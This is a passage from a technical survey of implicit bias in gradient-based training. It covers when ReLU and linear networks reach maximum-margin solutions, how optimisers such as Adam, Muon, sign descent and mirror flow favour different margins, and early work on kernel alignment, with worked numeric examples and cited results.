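Suppose the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query is (1, 0), and the first token is the better one. The smallest solution has Wz = (0.5, −0.5), which puts the scores exactly 1 apart. Multiplying W by s gives the better token a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), or 0.99995 for s = 10. The other token's weight shrinks exponentially as s grows, as the logistic loss does for a linear classifier.

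This margin separates tokens within an input, not classes of inputs. The softmax provides the exponential tail, so the loss does not need one and can even be linear. The layer also does not have to fit the training set. The loss approaches the value it would have if every input were reduced to its best token, and with a fixed output layer that value may be well above zero.

Transformers usually build W as a product KQ^T of two trained matrices, which changes the norm. As in a two-layer linear network with several outputs, keeping K and Q small keeps the sum of W's singular values small, so the bias shifts towards low-rank matrices. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved this for the optimal weights under a norm bound, as the bound goes to infinity. For gradient descent on K and Q, the evidence is experimental.

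The theorems on gradient descent apply only when W alone is trained, using full batches. Training can settle on an inferior token if that token is better than its closest competitors, the ones whose constraints hold with equality. Convergence to the best tokens requires further conditions, such as the first step ranking them highest and later steps keeping them ahead by a sufficient margin. In random problems with five inputs of five tokens each, the share of runs that found the best solution approached 100% as the token dimension grew.

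With a nonlinear output layer, a mixture of tokens can be better than any single token. Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that one part of W then keeps growing and excludes the irrelevant tokens, while another part stays finite and sets the proportions of the remaining ones. Their experiments with small multilayer networks on top of the attention layer were consistent with this, but they did not prove it.

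## Do nonlinear networks reach the largest possible margin?

Nonlinear networks do not always reach the largest possible margin. Even a ReLU network with two hidden neurons can converge to a KKT point with less than half the largest normalised margin. Several theorems guarantee the largest margin, but only for very wide networks, special datasets or special architectures. In some of these cases the network ends with a linear decision boundary, although it could represent a nonlinear one.

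### Why a KKT point can miss the optimum

The KKT conditions rule out any small change that would, to first order, shorten θ while keeping every margin at 1 or more. In a convex problem, this guarantees that θ is the shortest solution, because a small step straight towards a shorter one would be such a change. The argument fails for networks because their outputs contain products of weights, so that step can push a margin below 1.

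A hidden ReLU neuron with all-zero weights can make a network fail in the same way as the diagonal network that missed the l1 optimum. The neuron adds vσ(w·x) to the output, where σ(z) = max(0, z), so changing v or w alone leaves the output unchanged. Changing both by a small amount δ changes the output and |θ|² by about δ² each. This can increase the margin relative to the norm, but a first-order test does not detect second-order changes.

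### A neuron that never moves

Vardi and colleagues found this failure in the fully connected network f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x). The training inputs are (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both with label +1. Suppose v₁ is positive, w₁ starts with a positive inner product with both inputs, and w₂ starts with a negative inner product with both. The second neuron then outputs zero on both examples, and its ReLU has zero slope there, so gradient flow never changes v₂ or w₂. The first neuron has to fit both examples alone. The examples push the first coordinate of w₁ in opposite directions, and w₁ ends up pointing along (0, 1).

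Scaled to margin 1, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, so |θ|² = 8. The second neuron's weights are zero in this limit because they stay fixed while the first neuron's weights grow. If each neuron instead pointed along one of the inputs and fitted that input alone, |θ|² = 3.9 would be enough for margin 1.

The limit is also not a local optimum. If the product v₁w₁ moves from (0, 4) to (0.1, 3.6), the first neuron still gives (1, 0.25) a margin of 1, but it gives (−1, 0.25) only 0.8. The second neuron can add the missing 0.2 by pointing along that input, and |θ|² falls to 7.6.

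With random Gaussian starting weights, the start that leads to this failure occurs in about 0.6% of runs. Each neuron has a 7.8% chance of being active on both inputs and the same chance of being inactive on both. The 0.6% also accounts for the sign of the output weight and for the two neurons swapping roles. Flatter data make the failure worse but rarer. If 0.01 replaces 0.25, the limit has |θ|² = 200 when 4 would be enough, but only about one run in 100,000 starts this way. In a wider network, the same argument would need every neuron to start active on both inputs or on neither, which quickly becomes very unlikely as the width grows.

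### Which networks have a guarantee

The table gives the strongest guarantee that Vardi and colleagues established for the limit of gradient flow, once the network classifies every training example correctly. "None" means that the limit is sometimes not even a local optimum. "Local" means that it is always a local optimum but may not be global. "Active inputs" means that, in the limit, every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example.

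| Network | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | Global | None |
| Two layers, no shared weights | None | None |
| Two layers, no shared weights, no neuron vanishes | Global | None |
| Two layers, no shared weights, active inputs | Global | Local |
| Two layers, shared weights, active inputs | None | None |
| Deeper, fully connected | Global | None |
| Deeper, no shared weights, active inputs | None | None |
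| Each layer separately, any wiring and depth | Global | None |
| Each layer separately, active inputs | Global | Local |

Active inputs help a ReLU network because a small change to the weights then switches no neuron on or off, so near the limit each neuron is either linear or zero on each training example. Larger changes can switch neurons, so the guarantee is only local.

Shared weights can keep a network from reaching the largest margin even when no neuron is inactive. In one example, a convolutional network applies a filter w to the two halves of an input, (4, 0.71) and (−4, 0.71), and adds the results with output weights v. If w starts at (0, 1) and v at (0.71, 0.71), symmetry keeps both directions fixed during training. In the linear version, the filter (1, 0) with output weights of opposite sign gives 5.7 times the output for weights of the same size. The failure depends on exact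 symmetry, since any small component along the better solution would grow faster and eventually dominate. Most of the negative results in the table also depend on a chosen starting point.

The last two rows concern a weaker property, optimality within each layer, which linear networks always have. The two-neuron ReLU network also has it, because v₂ and w₂ are both zero and changing only one of them does nothing. But Vardi and colleagues constructed a ReLU network with four hidden neurons in which changing the first layer alone would improve the limit.

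### Infinitely wide networks

In the two-neuron example, no neuron starts in a position to fit one input alone, but a very wide network with random weights has neurons pointing in almost every direction. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) showed that in the limit of infinite width, gradient flow can then reach a global maximum of the margin.

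Their margin uses the variation norm to measure the size of the function. This norm is the smallest possible sum of the absolute values |c_j| when the function is written as a sum of neurons c_j σ(θ_j·x), where each θ_j has length 1. (An extra input fixed at 1 provides the biases.) A neuron with weights v and w has |c| = |v||w| and a squared norm of at least 2|v||w|, so the variation norm is half the smallest total squared norm of the weights, |θ|², that can produce the function. In the two-neuron example, the variation norm is 4 for the function that gradient flow finds and 1.94 for the best one. Maximising the margin for a given variation norm is a convex problem, although it has infinitely many variables.

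A short calculation shows why width helps. Under gradient flow, a neuron's size grows at a relative rate proportional to

Σ_i p_i y_i σ(θ·x_i),

where θ is its direction and p_i is the current influence of example i on the gradient. If some direction had a higher rate than the neurons that dominate the output, neurons that started near it would overtake them. In the limit, only directions with the highest rate can remain, and this is the optimality condition of the convex problem.

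The theorem has several conditions.

- The starting neurons must cover every direction. If they all start with identical weights, they stay identical and usually miss the optimum.
- Each neuron's output must depend smoothly on its weights. This holds for squared ReLU, but for ordinary ReLU Chizat and Bach have only a partial result with stronger assumptions.
- The influences p_i and the distribution of neuron directions must converge. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave its proof open.

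They also give no convergence rate for the full problem and no estimate of the width needed. According to *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), Ji and Telgarsky extended the proof to finite networks, but the required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### How the lazy limit differs

If only the output layer trains, the neurons keep their starting directions and the network is a kernel method. It then maximises the margin for the kernel norm rather than the variation norm. If f is the average of g(θ)σ(θ·x) over all directions θ, the kernel norm is the smallest possible root mean square of g, whereas the variation norm corresponds to the average of |g|. For example, if f uses only 1% of the directions and g is about 100 on them, the average of |g| is about 1 but the root mean square is about 10. A single neuron has a finite variation norm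 but an infinite kernel norm.

The variation norm differs from the kernel norm much as the l1 norm differs from the l2 norm in diagonal networks. The variation norm favours functions with few neurons, whose decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) shows this in two dimensions, where the kernel norm gives smooth boundaries.

When both layers train from very large weights, the initial tangent kernel determines the early classifier, as in diagonal networks. Chizat and Bach saw the same kind of shift in a ReLU network of 1,000 neurons, from the kernel's classifier to the maximum-margin solution for the variation norm.

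The choice of norm matters when only a few directions in the input separate the classes. Chizat and Bach bounded the test error by a power of R/Δ, where R limits the length of the inputs and Δ is the distance between the classes after projection onto r dimensions. The exponent is about (r + 3)/2 for the variation norm and (d + 3)/2 for the kernel norm, where d is the number of inputs. With r = 2 and d = 15, the exponents are 2.5 and 9. A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error, but in experiments with such data, training both layers gave a lower test error than training the output layer alone.

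### ReLU networks that reduce to one neuron per class

Suitable data can replace large width. A dataset is orthogonally separable if inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have negative or zero ones. Any training example can then serve as a linear classifier for the whole set. Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on such data by gradient flow from small, balanced weights. They proved that the limit is proportional to

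uσ(w₊·x) − zσ(w₋·x),

where u and z are non-negative constants. The vector w₊ is the shortest one with w₊·x ≥ 1 on every positive example, and w₋ is the shortest one with w₋·x ≥ 1 on every negative example. The proof also assumes that the support vectors of each class span the input space.

Early in training, the neurons that remain active turn towards one class or the other, forming at most one group per class. From then on, each group is active only on its own class, where it behaves like a linear network, so the earlier theorem for deep linear networks applies to each group separately. The stated success probability, 1 − 2^(−p) for p neurons, only ensures that at least one group exists. The proof implies that the probability of a given class having no group is at most (3/4)^p, which is negligible for a wide network.

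The resulting boundary is generally not linear. For example, if the positive examples are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the negative ones are (−1, 0.25) and (−1, −1), then w₊ = (0.33, 0.33) and w₋ = (−1, 0), and u and z are equal because both groups are present. The boundary follows the ray along (−1, 4). In a wedge of inputs that includes (1, −2), both neurons are inactive and the limiting output is zero. At margin 1, this classifier has |θ|² = 2.9. The best linear classifier is x₁, and computing it as σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁) requires |θ|² = 4, so the nonlinear solution has the larger margin in parameter space. Lyu and colleagues showed that on orthogonally separable data every KKT point attains the largest margin.

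In an experiment with 500 examples, 20 inputs and 100 neurons, Phuong and Lampert used random batches and dropped several of the technical assumptions. The first-layer matrix still had only two appreciable singular values after training, and most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction. The weight matrices of a four-layer residual network, which no theorem covered, also reached rank two.

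Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the theorem to several classes and cross-entropy loss, under further conditions on the data and the starting weights. Each class gets its own maximum-margin direction. The hidden activations of a class fall on a single line, and the lines of different classes are perpendicular. This form of neural collapse needs no weight decay and only as many hidden neurons as classes.

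### Leaky ReLU and linear boundaries

Leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1, removes the undecided wedge. Suppose a network has reduced to one positive and one negative neuron, so its output is φ(p·x) − φ(q·x). Since φ is strictly increasing, the output is positive exactly when p·x > q·x, so this nonlinear network has a linear decision boundary.

Lyu and colleagues proved that this linear boundary is the best one when the data are separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input x the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively* (2024) uses a decomposition that helps to explain the result:

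φ(z) = ((1 + α)/2)z + ((1 − α)/2)|z|.

The |z| terms add the same amount to the output at x and at −x. These inputs have opposite labels, so the terms raise one margin by as much as they lower the other and cannot increase the smaller of the two. A linear function with the ordinary maximum-margin direction achieves the largest margin in parameter space.

Symmetric data can still have nonlinear KKT points with smaller margins, so Lyu and colleagues had to follow training from the beginning. From small random weights, every neuron first turns towards the average of y_i x_i or its negative. The network then behaves almost like one with two neurons and converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier. With m neurons and small enough initial weights, training reaches this classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)).

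Adding three examples to the dataset can break the guarantee. Let w* be the maximum-margin direction of any separable dataset and let e be a unit vector perpendicular to it. Lyu and colleagues add Hw*, εw* + Ke and εw* − Ke, all with label +1, where H and K are large and ε is small. The first point dominates the average and steers the neurons towards w*. The other two lie on nearly opposite sides, like the inputs in the two-neuron example, and separate neurons could give them much larger margins. But training ends with a single kind of neuron, φ(w*·x). The resulting boundary is the maximum-margin linear one, but a nonlinear classifier has a larger margin in parameter space.

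This failure has probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), a bound that rises with the width m. It is consistent with Chizat and Bach's theorem because the two results take limits in a different order. Lyu and colleagues fix the width and then make the starting weights as small as necessary, which gives the neurons time to line up before they fit the data, whereas Chizat and Bach fix the distribution of starting weights and let the width grow.

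### High-dimensional data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, replaced symmetry with near-orthogonality. They fixed the output weights at ±1/√m and trained only the first layer. For n inputs of equal length, their condition is

|x_i|² ≥ (3n/α³) max |x_j·x_k|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of different examples. Gradient flow then fits the data from any starting point, and the margin problem has only one KKT point, which is its global optimum. All positive neurons become identical, as do all negative ones, so the boundary is linear. Every training example is a support vector.

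The resulting linear classifier may not reach the maximum margin. With equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, its margin is at least (1 + α)/2 times the maximum, or 75% of it for α = 0.5. The bound is weaker when the numbers are unequal. With α = 0.1 and three times as many positive as negative neurons, the decision boundary for two perpendicular inputs of length 1 with opposite labels is about 6 degrees away from the maximum-margin boundary.

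The condition on the data is strict. For 100 Gaussian examples and α = 0.5, each example's squared length must be at least 2,400 times the largest inner product between two different examples, which requires on the order of 100 million input coordinates.

The largest margin in parameter space does not ensure good predictions. Frei and colleagues consider inputs scattered around four centres, with label +1 near μ₁ and −μ₁ and label −1 near μ₂ and −μ₂. Every linear classifier is wrong half the time on such data. If the inputs have enough dimensions, the network fits its training set and attains the largest margin but still has a test error of 50%.

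Frei and colleagues studied ordinary gradient descent with a smoothed leaky ReLU and tracked the stable rank of the weight matrix. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix divided by the square of its largest singular value. When training starts from small random weights, the stable rank falls below a constant after one step and stays there. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) analyses both activations without smoothing. On nearly orthogonal data, the stable rank tends to 1 with leaky ReLU and stays bounded with ReLU, and all training examples end with the same normalised margin.

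The effect is weaker on real images with standard settings. Frei and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, and its stable rank never fell below 74. With starting weights 50 times smaller, the stable rank fell to 3.25, but training and test accuracy barely changed.

### Skip connections in one dimension

In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer ReLU networks with a single input. They added a skip connection a₀x + b₀ and left its two weights out of the norm. Every KKT point is then a global optimum, provided that the labels switch at least three times along the line and the inputs meet a mild condition on their position. Without the skip connection, the globally optimal functions are the same, but suboptimal KKT points exist.

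Their example has inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. If the norm also leaves out the hidden biases, a neuron that changes the slope of f by s adds at least |s| to ½|θ|². The function that minimizes ½|θ|² has slopes −2, 1 and −2, so its slope changes by 3 twice and the minimum is 6. Without a skip connection, there are also KKT points where ½|θ|² is 7 and 11, and their functions bend in unnecessary places.

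The proof uses the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so flipping the sign of a neuron's input changes the function only by a linear term, which the skip connection can cancel without penalty. This allows improvements that would be unavailable without the skip connection.

When the norm includes the biases, the best function is unique and has r linear pieces, where r is the number of times the labels switch. Safran, Vardi and Lee had earlier proved an upper bound of 32r + 67 pieces for any KKT point.

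Drabik and colleagues also trained networks with Adam and a small weight penalty. Among runs that classified every example correctly, those with a skip connection consistently reached or came close to the global minimum. Without a skip connection, the best runs also reached it, but the average usually stayed well above it.

These results do not carry over directly to training without a penalty. In the near-homogeneous theory of Cai and colleagues, the skip connection disappears from the limiting margin problem, and the problem without it has suboptimal KKT points. Nobody has yet determined how often gradient flow ends at one of them. Drabik and colleagues suggest comparing long training runs with their exact optimum, but warn that the direction of the weights may converge too slowly for a clear answer.

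## Does the choice of optimiser change which margin grows?

The margin theorems so far concern gradient descent, which measures a step by its Euclidean length. Optimisers that measure steps differently tend to increase a different margin. For Adam and Muon, which are common in language model training, it is harder to predict which margin grows, because a tiny constant or the learning rate schedule can change it.

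### Steepest descent in different norms

Steepest descent with respect to a norm compares all steps of the same size in that norm and takes the one that lowers the loss fastest. For a gradient g, different norms give these methods:

- With the l2 norm, the step points along −g. This is gradient descent.
- The l∞ norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, so every weight can move by the full amount without making the step any larger. The best step is −sign(g), and the method is sign descent.
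- With the l1 norm, all the weights share one budget of movement. The best step spends it on the weight with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent. AdaBoost works this way.
- The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. If the gradient matrix is UΣV^T, the best step is −UV^T, whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. This is Muon without momentum.

In the earlier one-point example, z = (2, 1), with a one-layer model and the exponential loss, the negative gradient is r(2, 1), where r = exp(−z·w). Each method therefore keeps its own update direction from step to step.

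| Method | Direction of each step | Solution at margin 1 | Quantity minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | Euclidean length |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33) | Largest absolute weight |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | Sum of absolute weights |

Sign descent gives both weights the same value, although the first contributes twice as much to the margin. Keeping w₂ below w₁ does not reduce the l∞ norm, which depends only on the larger weight. If both weights are 1/3, the margin is 1, and lowering either one means raising the other above 1/3 to keep that margin. The three classifiers here are the same ones that gradient descent reached earlier with three different network wirings.

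*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that, for linear models on separable data, the direction of w converges to a solution that maximises the margin measured in the optimiser's norm.

In a network with several layers, the norm applies to the individual weights, and its effect on β depends on how they are connected. In a fully connected linear network with L layers, if every weight is at most c in absolute value, then every entry of β is at most c^L times the product of the hidden layers' widths in absolute value, and the weights can produce every β within that bound. Maximising the l∞ margin in parameter space therefore requires, at every depth, the β whose largest absolute entry is smallest for a given margin on the data.

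### The matching margin in homogeneous networks

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2026) extends Lyu and Li's theorem from gradient flow to steepest descent with infinitely small steps in any norm. Once the total loss R of a homogeneous network of degree L is below 1, the smoothed margin log(1/R)/||θ||^L never decreases, where ||θ|| is now measured in the optimiser's norm. Every limit direction of θ is the direction of a KKT point of the problem of minimising ½||θ||² under the margin constraints.

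The proof resembles the one for gradient flow but does not need to split the motion of θ into radial and tangential parts. Let s be the largest inner product of the gradient ∇R with any vector of norm 1. Steepest descent moves θ at speed s, measured in the optimiser's norm, and lowers the loss at rate s². As before, −θ·∇R is at least L R log(1/R), and by the definition of s it is at most ||θ||s. So log(1/R) grows at a relative rate of at least Ls/||θ||, while ||θ||^L grows at a relative rate of at most Ls/||θ||.

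This argument rules out a decrease only in the margin that matches the optimiser, so other margins may shrink. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, proved convergence to ordinary KKT points only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded sign descent and coordinate descent. The newer theorem covers both, but it describes only the limit and does not bound how far the weights are from a KKT point at any finite time.

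### Adam and its stability constant

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then takes the step −ηm/(√v + ε). The stability constant ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 10^(−8) in PyTorch.

If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so the step is about −ηg/(|g| + ε). This is nearly sign descent while |g| is much larger than ε. But on separable data the gradient shrinks to zero, so ε eventually dominates the denominator and the step becomes about −ηg/ε, which is gradient descent with learning rate η/ε.

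Adam favours different margins in different settings. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), Bohan Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that a version of Adam with a fixed ε and no gradient averaging favours the l2 margin in homogeneous networks. In 2024, Chenyang Zhang, Difan Zou and Yuan Cao found that Adam without ε maximises the l∞ margin of linear classifiers.

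The one-point example shows how training passes from one to the other. Without averaging, and with η = 1, the equations are

dw₁/dt = 2r/(2r + ε) and dw₂/dt = r/(r + ε).

Starting from zero, their solution is, to a very good approximation,

w₁ − w₂ = (1/5) ln(1 + 5ε/(6r)), with 2w₁ + w₂ = ln(1/r).

Here r is also the loss. For ε = 10^(−8), this gives:

| Loss | Time | Ratio of the two steps | w₁/w₂ |
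|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 3.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10^(−8) | 6.4 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| 10^(−10) | 28 | 1.98 | 1.13 |
| 10^(−20) | 2 × 10^11 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| 10^(−50) | 2 × 10^41 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| 0 | ∞ | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At a loss of 10^(−10) the steps are almost those of gradient descent, but the classifier is still close to the l∞ solution. By then the length of w is proportional to ln(1/ε), and gradient descent must add a comparable length to change its direction. Since w grows only logarithmically with time under gradient descent, the time this takes grows as a power of 1/ε.

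Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, proved the same separation for full-batch Adam with both averages, on datasets where the l2 and l∞ solutions differ. When the learning rate falls like t^(−a) with a between 1/3 and 1, the steps turn into gradient steps after a number of iterations that grows like a power of log(1/ε), but the number needed to reach a given l2 margin above that of the l∞ solution grows like a power of 1/ε. For a = 1, the first number grows like a power of 1/ε and the second grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. In their experiments with ε = 10^(−11), 83% of the gap in l2 margin remained when the steps differed from gradient steps by 6%.

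Tsilivis and colleagues saw both phases in a two-layer network trained to tell apart two MNIST digits. Adam with default settings first raised the l∞ margin, as sign descent did. Later this margin fell and the l2 margin slowly rose, but only once the loss was below 10^(−7), long after training and test accuracy had settled. For a typical run, sign descent is therefore the better description of Adam.

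This description can fail with random batches. If each step uses a single example, v averages the squared gradients of separate examples instead of squaring their average gradient, so m/√v need not be close to ±1, even with ε = 0. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which this version of Adam converges to the l2 solution. It also proves that Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, converges to the l∞ solution with any batch size.

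### Adam's learning rate schedule

Even with full batches and ε = 0, Adam's averages m and v include old gradients, so it resembles sign descent only if gradients change little over the period the averages cover.

Suppose the learning rate follows t^α and the steps have nearly full size. The weights then grow like t^(α+1), and the margins of an L-layer homogeneous network grow like t^(L(α+1)). The increase in margin per step vanishes only if α < 1/L − 1. For three layers, the learning rate must therefore fall faster than t^(−2/3).

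Under this condition, Gronich and Vardi proved in their February paper that Adam without ε favours the l∞ margin in smooth homogeneous networks. They assume that the weights converge in direction to a solution with a positive margin. Their theorem covers squared ReLU, but it covers ordinary ReLU only if the suitably rescaled gradients of the outputs also converge.

In November, *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) examined learning rates that decay more slowly or stay constant. The analysis again sets ε to zero and uses continuous time, and it assumes that the loss goes to zero while the normalised margin stays above some positive value.

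| Exponent α | For three layers | Margin favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | Below −0.67 | l∞ |
| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − ½ | −0.67 to −0.17 | l∞, if the gradient converges to a direction with no zero entries |
| Above 1/L − ½ | Above −0.17 | A weighted l2 margin that differs between runs |

A constant learning rate (α = 0) falls in the last row for any network with more than two layers.

This happens because each step multiplies v by at least β₂, which is 0.999 by default. If the gradient fell much faster than √v, the steps would shrink exponentially and training would stall. If it fell much more slowly, the steps would stay near full size and the margin would grow faster and faster. Training settles between these cases, and the loss falls roughly like β₂^(t/2), or by a factor of ten every 4,600 steps. For every α above 1/L − 1, the learning rate hardly affects how fast the loss falls.

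Gradients and √v then shrink at nearly the same pace, so large gradients from early training can influence v forever. When α is above 1/L − ½, v for weight j approaches ω_jβ₂^t, where ω_j depends on the whole training run. Adam then becomes gradient descent with momentum and a fixed rescaling of each weight. Its limit directions are KKT points for minimising Σ_j √ω_j θ_j² under the margin constraints.

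Gronich and Vardi also proved that no single norm can replace this weighted one. In a deep linear network of any width, if a convex function of the weights describes Adam's limits for every dataset and starting point, as ½|θ|² does for gradient descent, then that function must be constant. The proof uses networks with one hidden unit per layer and two training examples. The example with the larger input produces large early gradients that determine the ω_j, and the other example determines the late gradients.

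In a numerical check, they trained a two-layer network of this kind on the points (2, 1) and (35, 0), both labelled +1, with a slowly increasing learning rate. From 142 different sets of initial weights, Adam reached widely spread directions, all of which gave the second coordinate more weight than the first. None of the l1, l2 and l∞ max-margin solutions does this.

They then trained three-layer ReLU networks to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images, with ε = 0 and very small starting weights. The l∞ margin was largest with α = −0.7 and smaller with −0.5 and −0.3. With −0.1 and 0, it was small and falling. With α = −0.3, the margin kept rising in some runs but fell without recovering in others. The loss fell at the predicted rate for every schedule except the fastest-decaying one, where it fell much more slowly.

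With ordinary starting weights, runs with ε = 10^(−8) had margins similar to those of runs with ε = 0 for most of training. Late in training, the l2 margin rose and, under the two fastest-decaying schedules, the l∞ margin fell, as in the experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues. At the end of training, the l∞ margin still clearly depended on the schedule.

### Muon

Muon updates whole weight matrices. It averages the gradient matrix over time, then replaces the average, whose singular value decomposition is UΣV^T, with UV^T. This step is called orthogonalisation. For a linear model with a matrix of weights and one example, the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1), every step is a multiple of the identity matrix. The solution at margin 1 is diag(0.33, 0.33), whereas gradient descent gives diag(0.4, 0.2).

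The weights of a linear classifier with several classes form a matrix with one row per class. According to Gronich and Vardi's February paper, Chen Fan, Mark Schmidt and Christos Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that exact Muon maximises the spectral margin of such classifiers, and that Adam without ε maximises the l∞ margin.

Gronich and Vardi extended the Muon result to smooth homogeneous networks, with the same kind of learning rate decay as for Adam. The relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. Engineers often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters. The relevant norm for this hybrid is the larger of the largest spectral norm among the matrices and the largest absolute value among the other parameters. If Muon's learning rate is ten times Adam's, the spectral norm counts a tenth as much.

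In experiments on MNIST with two-layer networks, gradient descent reached the largest l2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Signum and Adam the largest l∞ margins. This held for squared ReLU, which the theorems cover, and for ordinary ReLU.

These theorems assume exact orthogonalisation, but practical Muon only approximates it. It divides the gradient matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε of 10^(−7) and then applies a polynomial to the singular values five times to bring them closer to 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on linear data this version ends at the ordinary l2 solution, which has the smallest Frobenius norm.

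The reason is the same as for Adam. Once the gradient is far smaller than ε, the singular values entering the polynomial are close to zero, where each application multiplies them by about 3.44. Five applications therefore multiply them all by about 485 and leave their ratios unchanged, which gives a gradient descent step. But the theorem requires very small steps. With the logistic loss, inputs of length 1, default settings and no momentum, η must be below about 10^(−9).

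Removing ε does not restore the spectral margin. On the example diag(2, 1), five applications of the standard polynomial give a first diagonal entry about 0.62 times the second, which matches neither solution. Wu and colleagues proved that a different polynomial recovers the spectral margin if the number of applications grows logarithmically during training.

### Mirror flow

Mirror flow changes the geometry by applying the gradient to transformed weights:

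d∇P(θ)/dt = −∇R(θ),

where P is a convex function called the potential. With P = ½|θ|² this is gradient flow. Another choice, the hyperbolic entropy, transforms each weight into arcsinh(θ_i/√λ), where λ is a positive constant.

The two-layer diagonal network from earlier had the solution β = 2α²(sinh 2s, sinh s), so arcsinh(β_i/(2α²)) = z_i s, which grows in proportion to the accumulated gradient. Gradient flow on the weights therefore makes β follow mirror flow with the hyperbolic entropy and λ = 4α⁴. The slow approach to the l1 solution from a large starting scale corresponds to a large λ.

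Jacobs and Montúfar extended the margin theory to mirror flow in homogeneous nonlinear networks. Once R is below 1, a margin defined by the potential never decreases. The weights converge in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem that depends on the potential. It is an l1 margin problem when the potential is the hyperbolic entropy, and an l_p margin problem when the potential is (1/p)Σ|θ_i|^p + (λ/2)|θ|² with p ≥ 2.

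In a two-layer ReLU network, minimising the l_p norm amounts to minimising the sum of the neurons' strengths raised to the power p/2. Replacing one neuron with two of half its strength raises this sum by 41% for p = 1, leaves it unchanged for p = 2 and lowers it by 29% for p = 3. Minimising the l_1 norm therefore favours a few active neurons, while minimising the l_3 norm favours many.

Jacobs and Montúfar confirmed this with a student network of 100 hidden neurons that learned from a teacher with three. The hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights in a few neurons aligned with the teacher's, while p = 3 kept many neurons active. Each method reached the largest value of its own margin. The l1 margin was 18 times as large with the hyperbolic entropy as with gradient descent.

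Getting that close to the limit required a loss below 10^(−50) and steps that grew as the loss fell. For the hyperbolic entropy, the estimated time needed is of order exp((n√λ)^L) for n weights and L layers. With 100 weights and two layers, this is e^100 when λ = 0.01 but e when λ = 0.0001. In one experiment with p = 3 and a large λ, training ten times longer barely changed the neurons.

### Margins and test accuracy

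A different margin brought at most a small gain in accuracy on real images. Jacobs and Montúfar trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds and without momentum, weight decay or batch normalisation. Validation accuracy was 81.96% with the hyperbolic entropy, and 81.26% with either gradient descent or a potential with p = 10. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin, because they tuned the settings for each method and only the hyperbolic entropy trained stably at the higher of two learning rates. Sparser weights had a clearer practical benefit, since removing small weights then reduced accuracy less.

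In linear classifiers, whether a change of margin helps depends on the data. Fan and Szepesvári note that Adam's late shift from the l∞ to the l2 solution can improve or worsen predictions after the training error reaches zero, much like grokking and misgrokking.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the causal link more directly. Their teacher network had few non-zero weights, so they expected coordinate descent, which favours sparse solutions, to generalise best. More of its runs did generalise well, but these were not always the ones with the largest l1 margin. They then trained other networks by gradient descent until every training example was classified correctly, before switching to coordinate descent. The switch improved test accuracy only slightly, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. In this task, coordinate descent's main advantage came from early training, before the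 margin theorems apply.

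## Does kernel alignment appear in practical nonlinear networks?

Kernel alignment rises during training in many nonlinear networks, including standard image classifiers. Whether kernel regression with the final kernel reproduces the trained network is less certain, because the match is close in some experiments and only rough in others. The claim that alignment improves generalisation rests mostly on correlations.

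### How fast the kernel changes

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the tangent kernel of the convolutional network ResNet-20 as it trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured change by the angle between the kernel matrices at two times, so growth in the kernel's overall size did not count. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs and then at a slow, steady rate. The same pattern appeared when they kept the learning rate constant.

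Those early epochs also largely determined where training ended. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, trained the two copies on different random batches, and measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. The error rose sharply along the line when they made the copies at the start of training, but hardly rose when they made them after two to five epochs.

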